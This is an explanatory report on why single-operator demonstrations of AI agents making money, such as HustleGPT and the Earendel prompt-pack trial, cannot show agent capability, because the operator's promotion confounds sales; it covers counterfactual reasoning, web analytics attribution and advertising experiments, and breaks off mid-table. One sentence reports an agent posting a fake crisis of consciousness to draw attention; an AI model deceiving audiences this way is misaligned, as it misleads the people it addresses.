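# Why one-person demonstrations of AI agents cannot be taken at face value: promotion by the operator, traffic attribution and the limits of anecdote

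## What a one-person agent demonstration is and what it claims

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, a code editor, an email account or a payment service, to act towards a goal instead of only answering questions. A one-person demonstration is an informal public trial of an agent. One person, the operator, sets it up, gives it accounts and money, steps in when it gets stuck, judges how the trial went and reports the result, usually as a sum of money or a count of visitors, downloads or followers. The operator also tends to publicize the agent, because posting about the experiment brings people to whatever the agent is selling. Operator promotion is anything the operator does that has this effect. The question for this report is what anyone can conclude about an agent when the person who runs it also advertises it.

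### What counts as an agent

For years the people who built these systems could not agree on what "agent" meant. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled gathering 211 definitions on Twitter, which fell into 13 groups, before he settled on defining an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A program around the model, called the harness, gives it the goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use one of them, for example to open a web page or publish a product listing. The harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which uses it to write the next request. This repeats until the loop reaches a stopping point.

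Willison's definition does not specify how much a human does along the way, and other definitions disagree. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the word for systems that pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, require that the system do most tasks by itself but allow it to depend on a person for critical decisions. They give "make money" as an example of a goal that is high-level enough to qualify. So a reader who learns that "an agent" built a business does not know what the operator did.

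### The usual script

The format of these demonstrations is older than most of the agents used in them. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Mustafa Suleyman (2023) proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. A human would still approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign the papers, but the AI would do everything else, including the marketing. Hobbyists had started a few months earlier with smaller sums, in an experiment called HustleGPT that put GPT-4 in charge of $100.

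The 2026 versions keep the same form, with a small budget, an easily understood goal, a rule limiting human help, a public log or live counter, and a single headline number. *I gave my AI agent $50* (2026), by an operator who posts as itsMeBennyB, describes how an agent named Earendel was given $50 and the goal of buying itself a $750 computer, and took in $880.30 in a week by selling packs of AI prompts. Volner's *I Am an AI Agent Given $50 to Make Money* (2026) describes a month in which an agent with the same budget published 26 articles, drew 15 views and earned nothing. In *I Let Claude Code Autonomously Run Ads for a Month*, Liapakis gave an agent $1,500 and an advertising account in January 2026 and got 243 newsletter leads at $6.14 each, against a target of $2.50.

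Even operators who promise not to intervene still have to do a good deal themselves, because shops, banks and social networks design their sign-up pages for people. Payment services require proof of identity, and many sites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles that keep automated visitors out. Volner's agent looked for work on a site where companies post paid tasks, and found that roughly 80% of the listings either excluded AI entrants or required an identity check it could not pass. In *I Let an AI Agent Try to Make Money Autonomously*, vesper_finch gave an agent $70 and a rule that it alone would choose the product, price and marketing, but still counted five human tasks on the first day, all involving accounts and logins.

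The operator also pays for the budget in the headline and for the agent's computing, a cost that is easy to leave out. Volner's accounts list computing at $0 because the agent ran on equipment the operator already had. The operator writes the prompt too, which sets the goal and its limits. A prompt can affect the result in ways its writer did not intend. Liapakis told his agent that the experiment would end on day 30, and he suspects this is why it stuck to advertisements that already worked and took few creative risks.

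### Three claims in one headline

The title of the Earendel post ends with the words "It succeeded." A reader can take three claims from that: the money came in, the agent caused it to come in, and agents of this kind can do it again. Each claim could be true without the next, and each needs its own evidence.

The outcome metric is the number that an operator reports as the result. If the metric is sales, the payment service's records would show whether the reported figure is correct, provided that someone other than the operator can inspect them. A screenshot is weaker evidence because the operator chooses which one to show.

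Even with good records, whether a demonstration counts as a success can depend on the metric. Volner mentions another agent that took in $355 in three weeks while its AI subscriptions cost $400 a month, so it had revenue but made a loss. The wording of a headline needs checking too. Earendel took in more than the price of the computer, but its operator wrote "I ordered the Mac Mini that night", so a person bought it.

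The claim that the agent caused the outcome is harder to establish, because it depends on what would have happened without the agent, which nobody observed. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this kind of counterfactual with an umbrella. Saying that my umbrella kept me dry means that without it I would have got wet, or at least been more likely to. An operator can't live through the same week both with and without the agent, just as I can't walk down the same street at the same moment both with and without the umbrella. The agent's effect on revenue is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is the revenue with the agent and Y₀ is what the revenue would have been without it. The demonstration provides only Y₁.

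A causal claim about an agent is incomplete until someone states what would have replaced the agent. Readers tend to assume that Y₀ is zero because they think there would have been no product to sell without the agent. That is reasonable if the alternative is that nobody does anything. But if the alternative is that the same operator tells a similar story, to the same audience, about a prompt pack he wrote himself in a weekend, Y₀ could be well above zero, and no figure in the post would help readers estimate it.

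Promotion is a confounder here, meaning a cause of the outcome that occurs alongside the thing being tested, so that nobody can tell their effects apart. A gardener who tries a new fertiliser and starts watering daily in the same week will not learn which of the two helped the tomatoes. On the second day of the Earendel experiment, the operator's post on Reddit drew more than 200,000 views, and downloads rose from 43 to 156. Igelström and colleagues trace confounding to a common cause behind the exposure and the outcome. In a one-person demonstration, that common cause is the person's decision to stage an experiment in public, which both puts the agent to work and gathers the audience.

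A mediator can look just the same in the sales figures. It is a step through which the thing tested produces its effect. An alarm clock gets a commuter to work on time by waking her, and it would be silly to subtract the waking from what the clock achieved. Earendel published a thread on X about its own origins. In so far as the agent decided to write that thread, the visitors who came from it are part of what the agent achieved, while the visitors from the operator's Reddit post are not. (The operator approved the agent's tweets before they went out, so even this line is a little blurred.)

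The standard way to estimate Y₀ is to use a comparison arm, a parallel run that differs from the main one in a single respect. A baker testing a new yeast makes two loaves from the same recipe in the same oven and changes only the yeast. For an agent, the comparison could be a similar product with the same budget and publicity, where a person makes the decisions. Earendel's operator had no comparison arm, and neither did Volner or Liapakis.

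Most readers probably care more about whether agents of this kind can repeat the result. That is a question of capability, meaning what an agent can achieve through its own decisions and actions under stated conditions. Reaching the far shore once doesn't show that a swimmer can cover a kilometre in a calm pool, since the current may have carried her. Evidence of capability comes from further runs with the same model, tools and instructions, preferably under other operators, with failures counted.

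A claim that the result is repeatable requires a full statement of the conditions, including the audience. If Earendel's sales depended on a post with 200,000 views, the result might repeat only for an agent with a similar post. The pattern of sales is another reason for caution. By the fifth day the agent had only just passed $25, and nearly all of the $880.30 arrived on the sixth and seventh. One buyer paid $185, although the more expensive of the two packs had an asking price of $12. The operator thought people were "voting for the experiment, not just buying a PDF". That seems right, and it suggests the result will be hard to repeat, because the tenth agent that sets out to buy its own computer will be less of a novelty.

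Failed demonstrations need the same care. Volner's agent earned nothing, but Google had indexed only one of its 26 articles, so hardly anyone had the chance to become a customer. The run is some evidence that the agent could not find an audience by itself, but very little evidence about the quality of what it was selling.

### Benchmarks, launches and field trials

A benchmark is a standard test that gives every system the same fixed set of tasks and usually scores them automatically, so an operator's followers cannot raise the score. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmark scores can be too high, because developers can train models on tasks that resemble the test, and also too low, because an agent may fail on a CAPTCHA unrelated to the skill being tested. One-person demonstrations are more realistic than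 benchmarks, but they lack fixed tasks, uniform scoring and a large number of trials.

Many demonstrations are partly product launches. A launch aims to attract customers, and whoever runs it has no duty to find out why they came. In *I Gave an AI Agent $0 and Told It to Make $10,000*, Herron set an agent that goal with a limit of 180 days. The same post presented the toolkit of 78 functions the agent would use, so it advertised the toolkit regardless of the result. When a reader asked whether the agent had succeeded, Herron answered "sadly not".

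Field trials by teams most resemble the one-person demonstration, because they also expose an agent to real-world obstacles. In Project Vend, for example, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop. Kapoor and colleagues classify such trials as open-world evaluations. In their own, they had an agent build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review. They held two dry runs beforehand and logged the agent's actions. A human stepped in five times, and they gave the reason for each. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and one was due to the agent's failure to find a password it already had.

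Kapoor and colleagues measured success by whether the app reached the App Store. That depended on Apple's reviewers, not on how many people had heard about the experiment, which avoided most of the problem with promotion. Other teams may be less careful. Kapoor and colleagues also found that accounts of these trials often come only from the people who ran them and get little independent checking. They warn that headlines can overstate an agent's autonomy when nobody has carefully recorded the human help.

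## Why the operator's promotion confounds the result

The argument against crediting an agent with the number its operator reports has four steps:

1. The outcome metric depends on attention, because nobody buys, visits or follows something they have never come across.
2. The operator's promotion supplies attention.
3. The promotion starts when the agent starts, and the operator never varies the two separately.
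4. So a single run cannot divide the outcome between the agent and the promotion.

The conclusion is modest. The agent may have earned every cent, but the reported figure cannot settle whether it did.

Most of the numbers operators report depend on attention, and follower counts measure it directly. The exceptions are results decided by something other than an audience. Apple's reviewers decided the result in the App Store trial by Kapoor and colleagues, and an agent that trades shares would not need an audience either. A marketplace can also bring in buyers without the operator's help. Operation Talon's *Day 10* reports that an agent called Talon made one sale in ten days, a $29 playbook that the buyer found on a marketplace where nobody had promoted it.

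Whether the operator's promotion supplied the attention has to be checked case by case. If hardly anyone reads the operator's posts, there is little promoted traffic to subtract, so the argument applies mostly to demonstrations that succeeded. Publicity does not explain the result of the agent whose 26 articles drew 15 views.

Promotion often varies within a run while the agent operates throughout. Earendel's operator posted on Reddit on the second day, and *I gave my AI agent $50* records that the traffic had faded by the third and fourth days. Comparing the busy days with the quiet ones could at best measure the effect of the post, because the agent was running on all of them.

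A before-and-after comparison requires strong assumptions. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) lists two: the first result must not depend on when it is measured, and the first condition must not affect what happens under the second. A light switch usually meets both, unless the light has been flickering by itself. A Reddit post violates the second assumption because a person can read it on the second day and come back to pay on the sixth. The result is confounded simply because the operator never changes the agent while keeping the promotion the same.

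### Three missing cells

A simple alternative to the agent is for the same operator to run the business himself by following a checklist and writing the product. In either case, he may or may not promote the business.

| | Operator promotes | Operator does not promote |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent runs the business** | Observed: 100 sales | Missing |
| **Plain substitute runs it** | Missing | Missing |

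Suppose the operator's post draws 200,000 views and the agent's shop makes 100 sales. With the promotion held fixed, the agent's effect is 100 minus the number of sales the substitute would have made after the same post. The effect is 100 if the substitute would have sold nothing and 0 if it would have sold 100. If it would have sold more, the agent reduced sales, and the run cannot rule that out either. One sale per 2,000 views is such a low rate that effects of 0 and 100 are both plausible. A post seen that widely might sell 100 units of almost anything, though a dull product might sell none.

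Statisticians can often remove the influence of a confounder by calculation. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, give the standard formula, in which A is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it, Y is the outcome and s is a level of the confounder:

E(Y₁) − E(Y₀) = Σₛ [E(Y | A = 1, s) − E(Y | A = 0, s)] × Pr(s)

To adjust for a confounder, an analyst compares the average outcome with and without the treatment at each level of the confounder, then averages those differences according to how common each level is. In a one-person demonstration, the confounder is the operator's promotion, and its only level is "promoted", which contains no case without the agent. There are therefore no data on the outcome without the agent, and more careful analysis of the existing figures cannot supply them.

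Very different situations would produce the same 100 sales. The four below all assume that the substitute would sell nothing without promotion.

| Situation | Agent, no promotion | Substitute, promoted | Effect of agent, given promotion | Effect of promotion, given agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The story sells anything attached to it | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The product sells itself | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
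| Each brings its own buyers | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Neither works alone | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If neither the agent's work nor the operator's promotion produces sales alone, removing either one loses all 100 sales, so their effects correctly add up to 200. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) describes the same thing in medicine, where doctors can attribute one heart attack to both high blood pressure and high cholesterol. When researchers calculate each cause's share separately, the shares usually add up to more than 100%.

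Real businesses are probably closer to this case than to the one where promotion and product quality each bring in their own buyers, because the effects of the two multiply. Sales are the number of visitors times the fraction who buy. Suppose promotion raises the number of visitors from 100 to 10,000. If 1% of visitors would buy the agent's product and 0.5% would buy the substitute's, the agent sells on average 100 copies with promotion and 1 without it, while the substitute sells 50 with promotion and half a copy without it. Choosing the agent over the substitute therefore adds 50 sales with promotion but only half a sale without it, even though the agent is equally good in both cases.

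We cannot divide the result into a share due to the agent and a share due to the operator's promotion. Lewontin (2006) explains why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 essay on genes and environment. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick would not tell us how much of the wall each man built.

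So there may be no correct percentage of Earendel's $880.30 to credit to the agent. It is better to ask how many more sales the agent made than a substitute would have made with the same publicity (50 in the example), or by what factor the agent's sales exceeded the substitute's (2). Both questions have answers, but finding them requires knowing the substitute's sales with that publicity, which nobody observed.

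### HustleGPT

The best-documented early case is HustleGPT. On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, Jackson Greathouse Fall, a brand designer in Oklahoma City, gave it a prompt that *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they're using it* (Mollman, 2023) reprints. Fall told the model that it was "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" with $100, and that "your only goal is to turn that into as much money as possible". He would do everything it said in the physical world and report the cash total. He ruled out anything illegal and any manual labor. Two days later, on The Startup Ideas Podcast, Fall explained that he had excluded manual labor because the model first suggested buying a used lawnmower and printing flyers, and he wanted to stay at his computer.

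GPT-4 had no tools in this setup, so it was not an agent in the current sense. Fall did the clicking and buying. The model chose to create an affiliate site, which earns commissions on products it links to, about eco-friendly goods. Fall bought the domain and hosting for the site, called Green Gadget Guru, for less than $40, and the model budgeted another $40 for Facebook and Instagram ads.

Fall reported each step in a Twitter thread. The first post ended with "Follow along" and drew about 20 million views. Know Your Meme's *HustleGPT* reproduces his own tally, which rose from 3,713 followers at the start to 87,903 on 19 March. *How to use AI to bootstrap* (2023), an article by the financial technology company Mercury, reports that he had more than 100,000 within ten days. He passed 60,000 during a live CNN interview.

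Once the project had an audience, followers began to invest in it. One paid $100 for 4% of the revenue. Another put in $500 for 2%, from which Fall calculated that the company was worth $25,000. Mercury and Futurism report that the project raised $1,378.84 in about a day, but Fall's thread (2023) gives that figure as cash on hand. It therefore includes what remained of his own $100, and the sum raised was a little smaller. The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT* reports that after four days he put the total from investors at about $7,800, and adds that this probably would not have happened without the hype on Twitter.

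The business took in $130. Fall announced that figure on 19 March, and Mercury gave the same one a month into the project, so revenue seems to have stopped once the first wave of attention passed. Most of it came from promoted tweets, and none from sales on the site. Greg Isenberg, who hosts the podcast and had known Fall for years, paid $65 for one tweet in the thread to advertise his community for AI users, and said thousands of people joined. If Fall counted that payment as revenue, it was half the total.

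The updates soon slowed. On 12 April Fall announced that he would put his other work ahead of HustleGPT, and some followers accused him of grifting. The site had one finished article and a lot of placeholder text. Harrison Dupré reports in *Remember That Guy Who Gave ChatGPT $100 to Start a Business?* that when she looked at the site in March, she found no working product links, and no affiliate links or advertisements that could account for the $130. When she returned some months later, the address led to an error page. She could not determine whether the investors' money ever went into the business, though she thought Fall was more overwhelmed than malicious.

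By the morning after the first post, one Twitter user had told Fall that the thread "was not HustleGPTs idea and is apparently your main source of income". Three days later, another asked whether the AI or the publicity would be responsible for the final result. Fall said on the podcast that he had wanted to see what the model would do when it was down to its last $10, but its balance never fell that low once people started sending money.

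### Demand for the story

Because Green Gadget Guru never really worked, HustleGPT comes close to showing how much a story can bring in with almost no product behind it. It brought in some 100,000 followers and several thousand dollars. While the project was still going on, The Decoder's *HustleGPT* called it more of an advertising success than an entrepreneurial one.

Some customers would want the product no matter who made it, but others may pay to take part in the experiment because they want to see how it turns out. Mollman compared Fall's audience to people who watch others play video games. A payment service records both kinds of purchase in the same way.

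Fall's imitators used the same prompt without the 20 million views. *The HustleGPT Challenge* (jtmuller5, 2023), a software developer's public list of these ventures, listed 202, of which 27 had proved that they had made at least one dollar. This gives a rough idea of what belongs in the table's missing cell, an AI-run business without much promotion. The comparison is rough because many of the ventures were unfinished and owners had to send in evidence to be counted as earning.

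The list-keeper's own experience is more telling, because people were much keener to follow the experiments than to buy what his had produced. In *HustleGPT and a 1000 Star Repo*, writing as AI Co-Founded, he reported low traffic and no sales for a set of programming lessons he had built with the model. The list later showed earnings of at least a dollar for them. The list also collected about 1,000 stars, the approval marks that users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects. None of his earlier projects had received more than six.

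Another imitator built Savage Cards, which generated rude greeting cards. Tiny Empires reports that in two weeks its tweets got 130,000 impressions and users generated more than 480 cards. The significant payment, about $600, came from someone who bought the whole project. That buyer may have wanted the working app, but buying the project is different from buying a card.

The 2026 demonstrations show the same pattern. Earendel's thread about its own origins got 13 times as many impressions as its posts about statistics, and its operator concluded that storytelling was "the distribution engine". On the day of the Reddit post, eight people paid for a product that was free. One commenter thought the buyers "were rooting for a character". In *I am an autonomous AI agent*, an agent with two sales in ten weeks said it would try its own story "as the funnel".

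Operation Talon's *Day 9* attributes a rival's $8,400 in monthly revenue to his documenting the experiment in public from the first day. This is a guess based on comparing two businesses that may have differed in many other ways, so it has the same weakness as the headlines about agents. Still, it is interesting that Operation Talon's operator emphasized publicity despite having every reason to credit the agent.

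### Telling a confounder from a mediator

The agent does cause story demand in one sense, because without an agent there would be no story. Whether to count that demand towards the agent's effect depends on what the agent is compared with. If it is compared with a man who openly writes his own prompt pack, the AI story disappears along with the agent, so everyone the story attracted counts. If it is compared with a crude script that the operator announces as an AI agent, the story is present in both cases and its effect cancels out. A claim about capability calls for the script, because capability concerns what an agent's decisions achieve, whereas the story comes from its being an agent.

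The operator's posts can confound the result even though most of them go up after the agent has started. VanderWeele and Shpitser define a confounder as something already in place before the treatment begins, but they note that in a causal diagram it is enough that the treatment did not cause it. A piece of publicity is therefore a confounder if it would have appeared, and reached as many people, with the script running instead of the agent. To the extent that the agent's own choices produced the publicity or widened its reach, it is a mediator, and its effects count as the agent's.

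Attention is easiest to attribute when an agent posts from its own new account, because nearly all of it comes from the agent's own decisions. Such agents tend to get very little attention. Talon published more than 160 tweets in ten days and had two followers. In *Humans are for ideas, AI is for execution*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, the writer's agent posted a fake crisis of consciousness that drew 120 views and no likes. However, an operator's promotion can also bring followers to an agent's separate account. Earendel's account had more than 1,100 followers by March 2026, and some of them may have come from the operator's Reddit post.

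Sometimes the agent asks the operator for help. The a16z writer's agent suggested that she buy it a premium Twitter account. If she had agreed and views had gone up, the agent would have contributed the request, but she would have paid for the account. Much the same applies when an agent asks its operator to post to 50,000 followers. The request matters only if the operator would not have posted otherwise, and people who run public experiments usually post about them anyway.

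GPT's approval is even weaker evidence that it directed the promotion. Fall wrote that GPT had "agreed" to let him run an advertisement in the thread, which suggests that he proposed it. He later told Isenberg that he would probably have posted it even without the $65, so GPT's consent probably did not decide whether the advertisement ran.

An operator's unprompted post about the experiment confounds the result, as Fall's first tweet did. A later post's effect may be partly due to the agent, which may have done something funny or impressive that made the post worth reading. A crude script might have got the same opening post but had a duller second week. In that case, the agent is responsible for the extra readers in the second week.

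Whether press coverage is a confounder or a mediator depends on what drew the journalist. CNN invited Fall because his tweet had spread, so the invitation resulted from his own promotion. He then asked the model what to say, and it told him to use the airtime to hire a web designer and a writer, so the model was partly responsible for any applicants the announcement drew. Coverage would clearly have been a mediator if a reporter had found Green Gadget Guru while shopping for a bamboo toothbrush and written about it without knowing who ran it, but there is no sign that this happened.

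### Objections

Customers' payments show that sales took place, whatever the customers' motives, but they do not show that the agent caused those sales. The word "revenue" also needs care, because most of the cash Fall reported in HustleGPT came from investors who had bought a share of future income, and there was hardly any income.

Finding an audience is part of business skill, so attention that an agent finds for itself should count in full. A human founder who promotes her own company both makes the decisions and draws the audience, so we can judge her on the total result. In a one-person demonstration, the agent makes the decisions, but if the operator brings the audience, nobody has tested whether the agent can find one itself.

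The last reply is that the agent told the operator to promote the project. Sometimes it did, but the operator might have done the same without the advice. Most founders would post about their project on social media anyway, and the same advice can produce 200,000 views for one person and a dozen for another. Specific and surprising advice, such as naming a small forum the operator had never heard of, would count as a contribution by the agent. In HustleGPT, the order of events rules this reply out for the post that mattered most. AI Co-Founded reports that by the third day the model was advising Fall on how to engage his 50,000 new followers, but he had gained those followers before he received that advice.

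## How visits and sales are credited to a source, and what experiments show instead

A shop's visitor statistics list a source for nearly every visit and sale, but they can't replace the missing comparison. Analytics software assigns each visit or sale to a source by a bookkeeping rule, which marketers call attribution. If it assigns 60 of 100 sales to the agent's posts and 40 to the operator's, the agent's posts did not necessarily cause 60 sales. A scientist who attributes a sale to a post is claiming that the sale would not have happened without the post. Companies with far better records than any hobbyist have compared sales attributed in the marketing sense with sales attributed in the causal sense, and found large differences.

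### How a visit gets its label

When someone clicks a link, her browser sends the new site a request, which may include a line called the referrer that gives the address she came from. The line is optional, as the web statistics blog Analytics Toolkit points out, and browsers must leave it out when the source has no web address, for example when she types the address herself. Most browsers now shorten the referrer to the name of the site when the link leads to another site. So a shop can learn that a visitor came from Reddit, but usually not whether she clicked a link in the operator's announcement, a reply by the agent or a stranger's complaint.

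Tagged links are more precise. Whoever shares the link adds labels called UTM parameters to the end of the address, typically to state the source, medium and campaign. An operator could put "utm_campaign=operator" in his own links and "utm_campaign=agent" in the agent's, and the statistics would keep the two apart. But the sharer can write anything in a label, and the labels stay on the link when people pass it on. If a reader copies a link tagged as Reddit into an email, the statistics count the people who click it there as Reddit visitors.

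Sites also recognise returning visitors by cookies, small files stored in the browser. Analytics Toolkit describes the order in which an older version of Google Analytics, the most widely used web statistics program, checked these clues. It looked first for the automatic tag on Google's own ads, then for UTM tags, then for a referrer, and then for an earlier source stored under the same cookie. It recorded the visit as direct only if it found none of these. A cookie belongs to one browser on one device, so a woman who reads about a product on her phone and buys it on her laptop normally counts as two people.

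The program then sorts the sources into channels. Under the rules in Google's *Default channel group*, an unpaid link on a social network counts as Organic Social, an unpaid search result as Organic Search, and a link on a blog or news site as Referral. The new AI Assistants channel counts visitors who arrive from services such as ChatGPT, whether or not an agent runs the shop. The channels don't show who was responsible for a link, so visits from a thread the agent wrote and visits from posts the operator asked his friends to share would both count as Organic Social.

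### Direct traffic

"Direct" traffic includes loyal customers who type the address from memory, but also everyone else whose source the software could not identify. Google's *Understand (direct) / (none) traffic* attributes such visits to untagged links, redirects and link shorteners that strip out the tags, links in PDF files, and ad blockers. Visits from links opened inside phone apps are also often counted as direct, because they arrive without a referrer.

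In 2023 the audience research company SparkToro arranged more than 1,000 visits to a website from 11 social networks to measure how much of this traffic Google Analytics would count as direct. Google Analytics counted every visit from TikTok, Slack, Discord, Mastodon and WhatsApp as direct, and 75% of visits from Facebook Messenger carried no information about their source. Apps have changed since, so the percentages may be out of date. But people share stories in private messages and group chats, so some of the direct traffic in the days after an operator's post probably comes from the post.

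The operator's own visits can also be counted as direct traffic. *I'm an AI That Tried to Make $10,000 in 3 Days*, by an agent called Aura, describes a challenge with a starting budget of $200. The agent wrote a ten-chapter course on building AI agents in about three hours and put it on sale for $97. Reddit's spam filter removed its launch post, and Twitter limited the reach of its new account. By Saturday evening the sales page had no sales and four views, all counted as direct. According to the post, these were "just us checking our own link".

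The mistake is easy to spot among four views but would be much harder to spot among 400. An agent that opens its own product page once an hour to check that it works will make 168 visits a week, and unless someone has set the counter to exclude them, they will look like visits from interested people.

Other people's software also visits websites. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic reaching sites on its network, which handles requests for a large part of the web, is now automated. The share depends on what one counts. IBM's *The web's top user?* quotes 57.6% from Cloudflare's public tracker in June 2026, while TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) gets 35.49% from the same tracker for the third quarter. The higher figure covers web pages, while the lower one covers every file that visitors request,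 including the images, fonts and scripts on a page. People's browsers fetch these extra files but many bots skip them, so people make up a larger share of requests when every file is counted.

Much of this automated reading is for training AI models, which accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026). An agent that publishes dozens of articles may therefore attract automated readers that will never buy anything. Google Analytics leaves out the bots it recognises and misses crawlers that don't run its script, whereas a plain server counter includes them all, so it would be wrong to subtract 57.6% from a small shop's visitor count. Bots are most likely to inflate view counts and least likely to inflate paid sales.

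### One buyer under several rules

Suppose Ines reads the operator's Reddit post on Wednesday and clicks through to the shop, but doesn't buy. On Friday she has forgotten the address, so she looks up the product's name and clicks an unpaid search result. On Saturday she returns through a bookmark and pays $12. She uses the same browser throughout and her cookie survives, so the records are as good as they can be. Five common rules would divide her $12 as follows.

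| Rule | Reddit post | Search | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First click | $12 | $0 | $0 |
| Last visit of any kind | $0 | $0 | $12 |
| Last click, ignoring direct visits | $0 | $12 | $0 |
| Equal shares, ignoring direct visits | $6 | $6 | $0 |
| Time decay, ignoring direct visits | $5.41 | $6.59 | $0 |

(Time decay gives recent clicks more credit. In this version, a click loses half its weight for every seven days that pass.)

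Google's *Get started with attribution* explains that all the current rules ignore direct visits, unless all of the buyer's visits were direct. Google dropped the first-click, equal-share and time-decay rules in November 2023, but other programs still offer them. Even within Google Analytics, the same purchase can appear under two sources. The report on how customers first found the site would credit Ines's purchase to Reddit, and the report on the session in which she paid would credit it to search.

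Suppose Ines reads the post on Wednesday but doesn't click on it, and everything else stays the same. Reddit disappears from her records, and search gets the full $12 under every rule except the one that counts direct visits. Yet the post contributed just as much to the sale as before, since she would never have searched for a name she hadn't heard.

The default method in Google Analytics is a statistical model that estimates how likely a purchase was with and without each step the customer took. In Google's example, a customer who goes through four steps has a 3% chance of buying. Without the fourth step the chance would be 2%, so that step raises it by half. The model repeats this comparison for every step and divides the credit accordingly.

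Google calls this a counterfactual approach, and that description would be accurate if the 3% and the 2% were right. For Google's own ads, these figures have some basis, because the model learns from randomised trials in which some people did not see the ads. Nobody has run such a trial on the operator's Reddit post, so the model presumably has to compare people who clicked on the post with people who didn't, and the two groups are likely to differ in how much they care about AI agents.

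Even with better data, an attribution rule would divide each sale among the recorded steps, although the effects of those steps need not add up to the sale, just as the effects of the agent and the promotion need not. If Ines would have bought nothing without the post, and nothing without the search engine either, each has an effect of $12, the whole sale. If a friend was about to tell her about the product anyway, the post has an effect of zero, even though she clicked on it.

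The agent isn't in the table because analytics software tracks where visitors came from, not what the agent did. The agent may still have written the product, the sales page and the text that helped the page appear in the search results. To credit it with Ines's $12, we would need to know what she would have done if a plain substitute had run the same shop, and the two-by-two table doesn't include that comparison.

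Visit records can still rule out some explanations. If an operator tags all his links and they bring in three visits while the agent's bring in 3,000, clicks on his links account for almost none of that traffic. That would be worth reporting, though the tags don't show how many people read his post and searched for the product later.

### Earendel's sales

After the operator's Reddit post drew over 200,000 views on 19 February 2026, downloads of Earendel's free prompt pack "jumped to 156" from 43 the day before. *I gave my AI agent $50* does not specify whether 156 was the running total or the second day's count. If it was the total, as the wording seems to suggest, the second day brought 113 downloads, about one for every 1,800 views of the post. If it was the second day's count, the rate was about one for every 1,300 views.

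Downloads were therefore between 2.6 and 3.6 times as high as on the day before. The agent did not release its second product until noon on the third day, so the post is the obvious explanation. Some of the increase might have come anyway, for instance from people still discovering the agent's thread on X, but I would be surprised if most of it did.

The revenue is much harder to explain, because only 26 people paid and most of the money came after the Reddit traffic had faded. A reader of the post who came back days later to buy would probably show up as direct or search traffic. A last-click rule might well credit those late sales to other sources, and the post would then seem to have produced downloads but hardly any money. The operator reports the country and price of the large sales, but not how the buyers got there.

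He also says he posted in "other communities", without naming them or giving dates. There was at least one more source of publicity, Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products. Earendel's profile there shows that the agent joined on 24 February, the seventh day. In a thread on the site, *Ask me anything*, the agent put its earnings so far at about $375. If the dates and the figure are right, more than half of the final $880.30 came in after the agent wrote that thread.

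The Product Hunt thread has only 42 views and no replies, so it can't have brought in many visitors by itself. The product listing there may have brought in more. Nobody has said whether joining Product Hunt was the agent's idea or the operator's, so we can't tell whether to credit the agent with those visitors.

The small number of buyers makes these problems worse. The post mentions five sales of $50 or more, which together account for more than half the revenue. Without them, the agent would have missed its $750 goal by a wide margin. Even complete records of how those five buyers found the shop would be weak evidence of which publicity worked.

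### What advertisers found when they ran experiments

Large advertisers face the same question with millions of customers, and some have answered it by withholding ads at random. Their results are the best evidence of how wrong attribution can be.

The case closest to Ines's search comes from eBay. Someone who types "eBay" into a search engine already intends to visit the site, but if she clicks the ad above the free result, a last-click rule credits the ad with whatever she buys. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) report in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* that in 2012 eBay stopped paying for ads on its own name on the Yahoo and Microsoft search engines and kept them running on Google for comparison. Free search results replaced 99.5% of the lost ad clicks.

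Blake and colleagues also tested ads on other search terms, such as the names of goods. They had eBay switch these ads off in about 30% of America's 210 regional media markets for 60 days. A simple analysis of past spending and sales had put the return at more than 4,000%. In the experiment it was −63%, a loss of 63 cents on each dollar, with a margin of error from −124% to −3%. The ads did win over new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers who would have bought anyway.

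The first of these findings applies almost unchanged to an agent's shop. If the agent buys ads on its product's name, the statistics will credit the ads with visits from people who searched for the product because they read the operator's post. The loss of 63 cents on the dollar does not apply, because it came from eBay's huge number of regular customers, and a new shop has none.

Facebook's experiments tested more sophisticated methods than last click. In each, Facebook randomly assigned users to a test group, who could see the ads, or a control group, who never did. When the ad would have won the automated auction for a space on a control user's screen, Facebook showed the runner-up's ad instead. The difference between the groups gives the lift, the percentage by which the campaign raised page views or purchases.

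Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, then set aside the control groups from 15 campaigns and tried to estimate the same lift the way most advertisers have to, by comparing people who saw the ad with similar people who didn't. In half of the campaigns, the estimated lift in purchases was off by a factor of three, and the error was usually an overestimate.

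It was possible that 15 campaigns were too few, or that the methods were too old. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 experiments, more than 5,000 facts about each user and newer machine-learning techniques. These are the median lifts:

| Outcome | Experiment | Better method | Weaker method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
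| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

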